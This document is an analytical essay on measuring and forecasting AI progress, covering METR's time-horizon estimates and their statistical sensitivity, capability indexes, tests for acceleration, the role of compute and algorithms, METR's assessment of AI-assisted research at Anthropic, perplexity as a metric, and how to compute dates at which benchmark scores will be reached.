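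As a simplification, suppose that only the 31 tasks of eight hours or more matter, and that the model passes half of them. Chance then moves the success rate by about nine percentage points in either direction. The curve for Opus 4.6 is shallow, with a slope of about 0.6, so a change from 50% to 59% nearly doubles the estimated horizon. An error twice as large would more than triple it. The suite had no task over 30 hours, so nothing in the data ruled out the very high values.

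Because the long tasks provide so little information, results on short tasks have a surprisingly large effect on the estimated horizon. METR reran the fit for Opus 4.6 after changing all its results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. Although this only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. METR also tried several other curves that are less sensitive to this problem. For recent models, these curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

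A handful of tasks can also greatly change a model's estimated horizon. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the change came from the RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR thinks the most likely explanation is that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems, which make up RE-Bench.

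The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts take between a third and three times as long as the task's true length, and that 80% of experts' estimates are within a factor of four of it. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than they seem, because tasks whose times were overestimated are more likely to be in that group. METR tried to correct for this and estimated that accurate times would lower the 50% horizons of the best models in March 2026 by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

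More long tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would need 3,200 hours of skilled work, and more if some attempts fail. METR had human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1.

### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps

Charts of time horizons use a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold increase always covers the same distance. Going from three minutes to 30 therefore looks like the same achievement as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two achievements are in fact the same.

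They used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced ln t in METR's equation with a fitted spline, a flexible curve that converts the time a task takes people into its difficulty for AI. The curve can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others, but it can never fall. Their fuller version also estimates each task's difficulty from the results of all the models that attempted it, as item response theory does. It allows for tasks in the same family being similarly hard, and for repeated attempts tending to have the same result.

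The curve of task difficulty against human completion time is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. On METR's tasks, a job that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for an AI model than one that takes three. A small gain in ability is therefore enough to raise a model's time horizon from two minutes to 30, whereas the next tenfold increase takes a much larger gain.

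To check whether the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out about a fifth of the 79 task families, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the results on the missing families. Their estimates were more accurate than the straight-line version's on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new horizon lies outside METR's original 95% interval.

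This mainly changes the history of the GPT-4 period, when horizons were in that range. A model with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly more capable than one with a four-minute horizon, although METR's chart shows almost two doublings between them. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth over the whole period. Their own ability scores for the models, put on a suitable scale, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's numbers may therefore measure general ability on these tasks well, even where they don't accurately measure the length of task a model can do.

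The flat stretch may be specific to METR's tasks at those lengths. But difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond a day of human time, where METR has very few tasks. Another flat stretch there would make horizons rise sharply without much gain in ability, and a steep one would make progress appear to stall.

### A constant rate of failure

METR's logistic curve summarises results conveniently but doesn't explain why longer tasks are harder. One simple explanation is that a model has the same chance of making a fatal error for each minute the task would take a person. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. This half-life is the 50% horizon, h, and the probability of success on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h).

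This half-life model has one parameter for each AI model, the 50% horizon, which determines the horizons at all other success rates. For 80% success, 0.5^(t/h) must equal 0.8, so t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, and the 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The next table compares the half-life model with a logistic curve of slope 0.6, for an AI model whose 50% horizon is one hour.

| Human time for the task | Success, half-life model | Success, logistic curve |
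|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 99% | 92% |
| 6 min | 93% | 80% |
| 15 min | 84% | 70% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 30% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 16% |

METR's measurements are closer to the second column of results. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The ratio of the measured 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.09 for Opus 4.5 and about 0.10 for Opus 4.6.

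Part of this gap probably comes from METR's curve. In the altered record of Opus 4.6, where it passed every short task, the 80% horizon was over two hours and the 50% horizon was nine hours, a ratio of at least 0.22. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by a factor of about ten. He also found that four trend shapes fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts.

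The rest of the gap may arise because tasks of the same length differ in their risk of failure. GPT-5 always passed some two-hour tasks and always failed others, which can't happen if every minute of work carries the same risk. If a suite mixes high-risk and low-risk tasks, the success rate falls quickly at first and then levels off as tasks get longer, because the long tasks that a model still passes are mostly those that suit it. The half-life model could then be roughly right for each kind of task but wrong for the whole suite.

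The choice between the two curves matters much less for ranking models than for predicting when they will be reliable. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied both curves to a public collection of mathematical programming problems and found that they ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar size. METR tested a more general version of the half-life model, in which the risk of failure can rise or fall during a task, and it predicted held-out results about as well as the logistic curve. For reliability, the difference is larger. Under the half-life model, a 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of almost nine hours. With the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons found for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon would be under three hours.

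### Inferring human time from model results

Most benchmarks have no human times because timing people is slow and costly. *BRIDGE* (2026) reverses METR's approach by estimating human times from AI models' results. It first fits a two-parameter item response model to the results of many AI models, which gives each task a difficulty without using human times. It then fits a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of time on METR's tasks, which do have human times (R² = 0.81). This line converts the difficulty of any other task into an estimate of how long the task would take a person.

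*BRIDGE* applies the line to four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), GDPval (work products from various professions) and Cybench (hacking competitions). The Cybench estimates can be checked because the competitions recorded how long the first successful team took on each problem. The estimates agreed well with these times, and better than estimates from two simpler methods, one of which was to ask a language model to guess.

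The method is weakest when applied beyond METR's tasks to other kinds of work. The line holds for a GDPval task only if human time and AI difficulty are related there as they are in software, and Mertens and colleagues found that length only weakly predicted success on ordinary office tasks. If a model fails a ten-minute job because it can't read a diagram, the method will overestimate how long the job takes people. Even within software, three-minute and 25-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so their difficulty can't be used to tell them apart. The estimated times are useful for putting benchmarks in order, but they can't serve as independent evidence that long tasks are hard for AI.

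### Objections to the tasks and the people

In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin argues that METR's chart deserves very little of its influence and reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. His first objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, and he takes much of the evidence from METR's own paper. A program scores every task, which excludes work whose quality is a matter of judgement. None of the tasks involves cooperating or competing with anyone, and few require careful use of a limited resource or penalise a single mistake. His second objection is that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

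METR accepts much of the first objection. In a January note, Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, lists ways people had read too much into the results (METR, 2026). Horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude. They are about the same in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, partly because models perceive screens poorly. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, which Kwa could not explain, since price ought to reflect hours of work. He adds that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

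METR's choice of whom to time and how to count their times could bias the horizons in either direction. Top engineers, such as those at AI companies, and people who already knew the code would finish faster, which would make the horizons shorter. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours. But METR leaves out failed attempts. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than that, and counting such attempts would lengthen the recorded times and the horizons. Using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would also raise the times, by about 25%.

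These biases matter a good deal for the claim that a model can do a particular number of hours of work, but less for the doubling time. METR's longest tasks take roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest, and a bias that overstates or understates every task's length by the same factor doesn't change the trend. Witkin's objection is more serious if the error grows with length, which is possible because experts estimated the times of most of the long tasks. If all those estimates were double the true times, the newest models' horizons would be about half as long, while GPT-4's would stay the same. Kwa reports that a colleague, Tom Cunningham, raised this as a reason to doubt the apparent acceleration in 2025.

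METR's supporters also point to other fields, where horizons start from different levels but have also grown exponentially. In a reply published by Transformer, Witkin says this isn't independent confirmation, because many of the human times in those fields are guesses, the tasks are similarly artificial, and AI companies train their models hard on all of them. His point about training is the strongest, because such training could produce a rising trend on tests without an equal rise elsewhere. Kwa concedes part of this, saying that companies can turn any task that a program can score into training material, so a benchmark of such tasks tends to overestimate performance on real work.

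Witkin is right that the chart can't show how much of an ordinary job AI can do, but he goes too far in doubting that it shows anything of substance. In 2023 the best model failed most self-contained programming tasks that take a person 15 minutes, and models now complete many that take a full day or more. Errors in the human times are far too small to explain that change.

### Converting capability scores into time horizons

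Ho and colleagues connected the two kinds of measurement. Using models that had both a capability score and a METR horizon, they fitted the formula:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

C is the model's capability on the scale that puts WinoGrande at zero. For GPT-5, C is 2.65, so the exponent is 5.20 and the horizon is about 181 minutes. METR first measured it at 137 minutes. The same calculation works for the GPT-4 models whose capability scores were given earlier.

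| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR, first suite | METR, Time Horizon 1.1 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 3.8 min | 5.4 min | 3.5 min |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7.0 min | 9.2 min | 5 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 min | 138 min | 214 min |

The formula's results all fall between METR's older and newer estimates. This shows a good fit more than a successful prediction, since the formula came from METR's data. That a straight line works at all is still informative, because the capability scores come from dozens of benchmarks, many of them unrelated to programming, and were calculated without data on how long tasks take people.

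According to the formula, the horizon doubles whenever capability rises by 0.19 units, or about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier moves at about 0.55 units a year, which implies a doubling time of 4.1 months. METR's figure for models released since 2023 is 131 days, or 4.3 months.

The exponential also magnifies errors. A capability score that is 4.5 index points too high, which is within the usual uncertainty for a new model, doubles the predicted horizon. For GPT-6 Astra, which scores 166 on the index, the formula predicts a horizon of about 36 hours. Kinniment and colleagues report 27 hours for the best public models. The two figures are fairly close, considering that the formula is a year old, Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method, and 36 hours is longer than any task in the suite the formula is based on.

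## Fitting the trend over time and testing for acceleration

Ho and colleagues estimated the rate of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) by fitting a straight line to the capability scores of frontier models, plotted by release date. They included only models that scored higher than every earlier model. A year's progress at this rate is about the gap between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65).

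Companies also release small, cheap models, and including those would mix progress at the frontier with decisions about what to sell. But keeping only record-setting models leaves few data points and favours models whose scores are too high by chance, since overestimated models are more likely to set records. It can also exclude strong models, such as Claude Opus 4.7, which set no record on Anthropic's internal index because the more capable Claude Mythos Preview had come out first.

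The formula that converts capability scores into METR time horizons turns this slope into a doubling time. The natural logarithm of the horizon rises by 3.69 for each unit of capability, so:

doubling time = ln 2 / (3.69 × 0.55) = 0.34 years, or about 4.1 months

The ends of the slope's interval give 5.0 and 3.4 months. The real uncertainty is wider because 3.69 is also an estimate.

### Testing for a change of pace

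Fitting a single straight line assumes a constant pace. To test that assumption, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, estimating the date of the break as well as the two slopes. Their threshold for an acceleration was a later slope more than twice the earlier one.

With real data, the break falls in April 2024. The slope is 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95, just below the threshold. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering), in September 2024. The break is therefore slightly early for the usual explanation, which is the arrival of reasoning models.

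Ho and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data, in which models' capability began to rise faster at a known date and benchmarks' difficulty rose steadily. They tried to recover the change from the simulated scores alone. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise mattered far more than the size of the acceleration. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

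But when the simulated pace never changed, the method still raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If the prior chance of a recent doubling is 20% and the test never misses a real one, 100 such cases would produce 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so an alarm would raise the probability of a doubling only to 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

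False alarms are common because the program can put the break wherever it improves the fit, and a couple of high scores at the end of the record can look like a new trend. Anthropic's April 2026 estimates for Claude Mythos Preview depended heavily on where the break was placed. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth on the company's index rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of more than four. Few models came after either break, so a single release largely determined the new slope.

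A single release can also lie above the trend without a change in the rate of progress. If a company makes an unusually large one-off increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), its next model jumps ahead, but later models may improve at the old rate from that higher level. It takes several more releases to tell a one-off jump from a steeper trend.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a stricter test, judging each curve only by how well it predicts scores it was not fitted to. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date, to the data up to some point. It measured each curve's errors over the following six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. It did this for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and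 an index built from WeirdML's machine-learning problems.

For the first three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. This may be because models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies have been training for, or because the data include only about a year from before reasoning models. On each of the three accelerating measures, several other upward-bending curves did nearly as well as the pair of lines. Together, these results are good evidence that progress on mathematics and programming tests sped up in 2024. They don't establish that the pace is still increasing, and other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

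### Compute and algorithms

The trend line contains no causes. To look for them, Ho and colleagues added a second equation:

C = k log F + b

F is the compute used in a model's final training run, and the logarithm is natural. The coefficient k sets how much capability rises with a given increase in compute. The remainder, b, represents algorithmic quality, which covers everything that lets one model do better than another with the same compute, such as better design or data.

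Compute and algorithms have improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size. They had enough data for three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln 10 = 0.39 units, or about eight and a half months of progress at the trend rate.

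With k fixed, b can be calculated for each frontier model from its score and training compute, and it rose across models by 0.297 units a year. If C stays constant, a rise of 0.297 in b lets k log F fall by the same amount, so F can fall by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. A company could therefore reach a given capability with about a sixth of the compute needed a year earlier.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
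|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

The range from 1 to 50 is so wide because k affects the estimate in two ways. If compute is less useful (a lower k), better algorithms must explain more of the observed progress, and each unit of that progress is equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out. The equation also assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale, although some innovations may help mainly in very large training runs. The factor of six is therefore useful only as a rough central guess. The rise in b is less uncertain, at roughly 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

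The decomposition helps in judging claims of acceleration. Compute that grows by the same factor every year adds the same amount to C every year, which gives a straight line. For compute alone to bend the line upwards, its growth factor has to increase. To raise the pace from 0.55 to 1.05 units a year, the yearly growth factor would have to be e^(0.5/0.168), or about 20, times its usual value. The same increase could come from b rising by an extra 0.5 units a year because people or AI models find improvements faster.

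### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If AI models speed up the research that produces better models, extrapolating a straight line will give dates that are too late. METR (2026) gives this as its reason for studying recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. Forecasters in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) thought a large effect was unlikely to come soon. The median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that the growth rate of effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029.

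From August to October 2026, METR examined the question inside Anthropic. According to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the assessment at length, METR staff saw benchmark scores for internal models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and surveys of employees, and held about 15 interviews. They found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own index, the AECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

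METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate as about 80%, with a great deal of uncertainty. Taken literally, AI assistance accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in pace, so other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times the old one. METR thinks those other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that METR considered a burst of hiring, new data and a research breakthrough. Any of these might have started the acceleration, but they did not explain why it lasted.

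The survey results are more dramatic but less informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These answers came from informal polls on Slack, and METR treated them as very weak evidence.

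Even accurate answers would not translate directly into faster progress. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the researcher's work as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Experiments also have to wait for computers. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that research as a whole would go twice as fast once individual researchers were about 3.5 times as productive.

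Outsiders can't properly check the attribution because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the public version, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but without the redacted evidence, outsiders have to rely largely on METR's judgement for the 80%. The 1.9, a slope fitted to test scores, has better support.

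### What unreleased models change

A few weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. According to thezvi, these internal models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace, as someone could if they looked only at public models.

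A constant delay between finishing and releasing models does not hide an acceleration. If a company always released its best model three months after finishing it, the public trend would have the same slope as the internal one but run three months later. Including internal models changes the result when they add recent months that the public record doesn't yet cover, or when the delay has grown. All models also have to be dated by the same event. Plotting old models by release and new ones by the end of training would shift the newest points earlier and make the trend look steeper than it is.

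Public scores across the industry show no comparable change. Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, at 154 on the ECI, and Claude Fable 5.1 stood at 166 in October 2026. The difference is 12 points in 11 months, or about 13 a year. Ho and colleagues found a slope after April 2024 equivalent to about 16 points a year. This is only a rough check, since each score is uncertain by several points and Epoch AI regularly recalculates the index. But if progress across the whole public frontier had doubled in speed in late 2025, the gap between these two models should have been closer to 30 points.

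### The dispute over the cause

Critics of METR's assessment say rising inputs could explain the faster progress instead. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* names David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind among the sceptics, who complained that the assessment lacked rigour after the redactions or pointed out that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capability. If progress is faster only because Anthropic is buying more inputs, it will slow when that spending slows.

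METR's finding about training compute answers only part of this objection. Companies also spend money on experiments, staff and running AI agents, and higher spending on these would appear in the equation as a faster rise in b. The two explanations also overlap, because a company that pays for ten times as many hours of work by AI agents is both using more AI assistance and buying more input. Forecasts depend on whether the same spending now produces more progress than before, and the public version of the assessment doesn't establish this. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

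Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. METR lists an unusually slow start as a reason its estimate may be too high, and the scores from Ho and colleagues partly support this. In March 2024 Claude 3 Opus, at 1.67, was slightly ahead of GPT-4. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025 at 2.26, a month after OpenAI's o3 at 2.51. Anthropic's pace between its two models was about 0.49 units a year, compared with 0.69 for the frontier as a whole. A 1.9-fold increase would bring it to 0.93, only about a third faster than the industry had been moving. At 1.5, the low end of METR's interval, Anthropic would have roughly matched the industry's earlier pace.

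This comparison rests on two models and mixes two indexes, so it can't replace METR's estimate, but it suggests that "twice as fast" describes Anthropic better than it describes AI in general. A company that is catching up should slow down when it reaches the front. Rodriguez says the three internal models are better than any the public has seen, which counts against the catch-up explanation, though other companies have unreleased models too.

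Total growth can also accelerate when no company speeds up, if the companies are growing at different rates. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the combined growth rate gradually rose as Anthropic's share increased. The capability frontier could bend in the same way where one company's steeper trend line crosses a rival's, even if both lines are straight. This might explain a bend in the industry's trend, but not one within Anthropic's own scores.

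Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that a month later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' capabilities.

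The two statements are compatible if AI assistance has been offsetting the growing difficulty of research. Research tends to get harder as the easier improvements run out, and AI assistance might keep a trend line straight that would otherwise have flattened. An index tracked over time is better evidence of the pace of progress than a remark in an interview. It is therefore quite possible that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by October 2026 but not yet to the same degree at Google. Whether a steeper line on any of these indexes means faster underlying progress depends on what their units measure.

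### Perplexity as a different yardstick

OpenAI has proposed a measure that doesn't depend on a choice of benchmark tasks. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to publish the log-perplexity of their base models. A base model is the product of pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Log-perplexity measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen:

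L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower log-perplexity is better. A log-perplexity of 0.76 means the model gave the right token a probability of about 47% on average (geometric mean), and 0.69 means about 50%.

Pachocki wants a common basis for safety standards, including agreements to limit the pace of development. thezvi reproduces much of the proposal and the reactions to it. Perplexity is attractive as a measure of progress mainly because it has no pass mark and does not saturate the way an exam does. It also captures gains from better algorithms, which a measure of compute alone would miss.

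Its largest defect is that it leaves out everything after pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were released almost three years apart, but OpenAI's figures for them differ little, even though GPT-5 scored about 25 points above GPT-4 on the ECI. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning. METR had rejected perplexity for this reason in its 2025 study and instead defined progress by the judgement of a hypothetical expert panel.

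The acceleration also appears later in perplexity than in the ECI. The ECI trend steepens in spring 2024, while OpenAI's base models improved little in perplexity until GPT-5.3 and then made large gains up to GPT-6.2 and the internal model after it. The two measures are needed together to see both the 2024 speed-up and the later change in the source of progress.

Comparing models from different companies is difficult because companies divide text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's tokens and test text for its MAI-2 Base, which scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests reporting bits per byte in future, which divides the total error by the length of the text in bytes. OpenAI's test text is also small. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI trends, worries that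 the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

Forecasters can still only guess which abilities will appear at a given perplexity. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a perplexity of about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know which. Each benchmark has a difficulty on the capability scale, so a forecaster can read off the capability level at which a model should score 50%. Nobody has yet worked out the equivalent for perplexity, so a forecaster who predicts 0.69 by a certain date can't tell from that what a model will then be able to do.

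## Computing the date when a benchmark will be reached

A benchmark's difficulty and slope determine how capable a model must be to get a given score, and the trend line shows when the best models should be that capable. To get a date, a forecaster first solves the score equation of Ho and colleagues for capability. For a target score p:

C = D + ln(p/(1 − p))/α

The last term is the log-odds of the target divided by the slope. It is zero for a target of 50%, positive for higher targets and negative for lower ones. If the best current model has capability C₀ and the frontier rises by g units a year, the wait in years is:

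T = (C − C₀)/g

### A worked example

For example, an invented benchmark has a difficulty of 3.2 and a slope of 2. GPT-5, the best model in August 2025, has a capability of 2.65, and the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year. A score of 50% requires a capability of 3.2, which is 0.55 units above GPT-5's, so the best model should reach it in August 2026. A score of 90% requires a capability of 3.2 + 2.197/2, or about 4.30. That is 1.65 units above GPT-5's, so the best model should reach it three years later, in August 2028.

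The expected score each August from 2025 to 2029 is 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 96%. A straight line through the first three scores would reach 100% in August 2028, when the expected score is 90%.

| Pace (units a year) | Slope | Score in August 2025 | 50% mark | 90% mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2 | 25% | August 2026 | August 2028 |
| 1.10 | 2 | 25% | February 2026 | February 2027 |
| 0.55 | 5 | 6% | August 2026 | May 2027 |
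| 1.10 | 5 | 6% | February 2026 | July 2026 |

Doubling the pace of progress halves the time it takes to reach any given score. Raising the slope to 5 doesn't change the 50% date, but it brings the 90% date forward by 15 months because the tasks are closer together in difficulty. Going from 10% to 90% then takes about 1.6 years instead of four.

### How errors affect the date

If the estimate of the benchmark's difficulty is wrong by 0.1 units, every date moves by about two months. An error in the pace matters more the further away the target is. Ho and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67 for the pace, which puts the 50% mark between June and October 2026 and the 90% mark between January 2028 and April 2029.

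That interval is too narrow, because the pace also depends on which years go into the fit. When Ho and colleagues added results from before 2023, their estimate of the pace fell to 0.42, which would move the 90% mark to July 2029. Their estimate of 0.69 for the period after April 2024 would move it to December 2027.

Errors in difficulty and slope usually come together, since both estimates rest on the same scores. Suppose the only thing known for certain is that the best model scores 25%. A slope of 1 then implies a difficulty of 3.75, and a slope of 4 implies 2.92. With the lower slope, the 50% mark falls in August 2027 and the 90% mark in August 2031. With the higher one, they fall in February 2026 and February 2027. Rewriting the formula in terms of log-odds shows why:

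T = (target log-odds − current log-odds)/(αg)

Difficulty no longer appears in the formula, so the date depends on the current score and αg, the rate at which the log-odds rise. In the original example, αg is 1.1 a year.

In *A benchmark is a sensor*, Ihle and Bynke estimate how much less precisely a score measures capability near the ends of the curve. They estimate that a model scoring 50% on the non-public problems of FrontierMath's Tier 4 has an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and that a model scoring 95% has an ECI of 176 ± 4. At about 13 ECI points a year, the first margin equals three weeks of progress and the second nearly four months.

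The margin is the random noise in the score divided by the steepness of the curve at that point, αp(1 − p), which is about five times as large at 50% as at 95%. Ihle and Bynke assume the noise is the same at every score, but they note that scores vary less near the ends of the curve, so the margin of 4 is probably too wide. The same calculation applies to dates. On the invented benchmark, four percentage points of noise move the 50% date by less than two months and the 90% date by about five months.

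The forecast dates for targets near 100% also depend on the choice of curve. The cut-off straight line predicts scores about as well as the logistic curve. If it were equally steep at the midpoint, it would reach 90% in January 2028 and 99% in May 2028. The logistic curve doesn't reach 99% until October 2030, so I would not trust either date for 99%.

None of these margins accounts for a new method that changes the trend. If a new method doubled the pace from August 2026, the 50% date would not change, but the 90% date would move from August 2028 to August 2027. A one-off jump of 0.3 units would bring every later date forward by six or seven months. Ho and colleagues checked what their method would have predicted in September 2024, when reasoning models were arriving, and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They deliberately chose the worst moment for the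 test, so the small error is fairly reassuring, but the next new method could have a larger effect.

### When every model scores near zero

Suppose that a benchmark has 50 problems and the best model solves none. Its true success rate could be as high as 6%, since a model with that rate would score zero about one time in 20. It could also be 0.1% or less. If the true rate is 6% and the slope is 5, the model will reach 50% in a year. If the rate is 0.1%, reaching 50% will take more than six years with a slope of 2 and more than twelve with a slope of 1. A score of zero is consistent with all of these dates, so it rules out very early dates but doesn't limit how late the date could be.

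Forecasts based on the first few successes are imprecise. Suppose two models 0.3 units apart score 2% and 6%. Their log-odds differ by 1.14, which implies a slope of 3.8 and puts the 50% mark about 16 months after the better model. On a benchmark of 50 problems, those scores mean one and three problems solved. If the weaker model had solved one more, the estimated slope would fall to 1.4 and the estimated time to 50% would rise to about three and a half years. Ho and colleagues compare this difficulty with David Owen's 2024 finding that forecasts are especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the curve.

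### Floors and ceilings

The formula so far assumes that scores can run from 0% to 100%. If guessing gives a floor f and faulty questions impose a ceiling c, the required capability becomes:

C = D + ln((p − f)/(c − p))/α

D now marks the point halfway between floor and ceiling. If the invented benchmark had a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 93%, the date for reaching 50% would move earlier, to February 2026, because guessing alone would supply half of that score. The date for reaching 90% would move later, to May 2029, and no model would ever reach 95%.

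In practice, it is hard to tell where a benchmark's ceiling is. SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software, seemed to be close to its ceiling in early 2026. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and in February OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it no longer considered the benchmark a useful measure of frontier models. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 84%.

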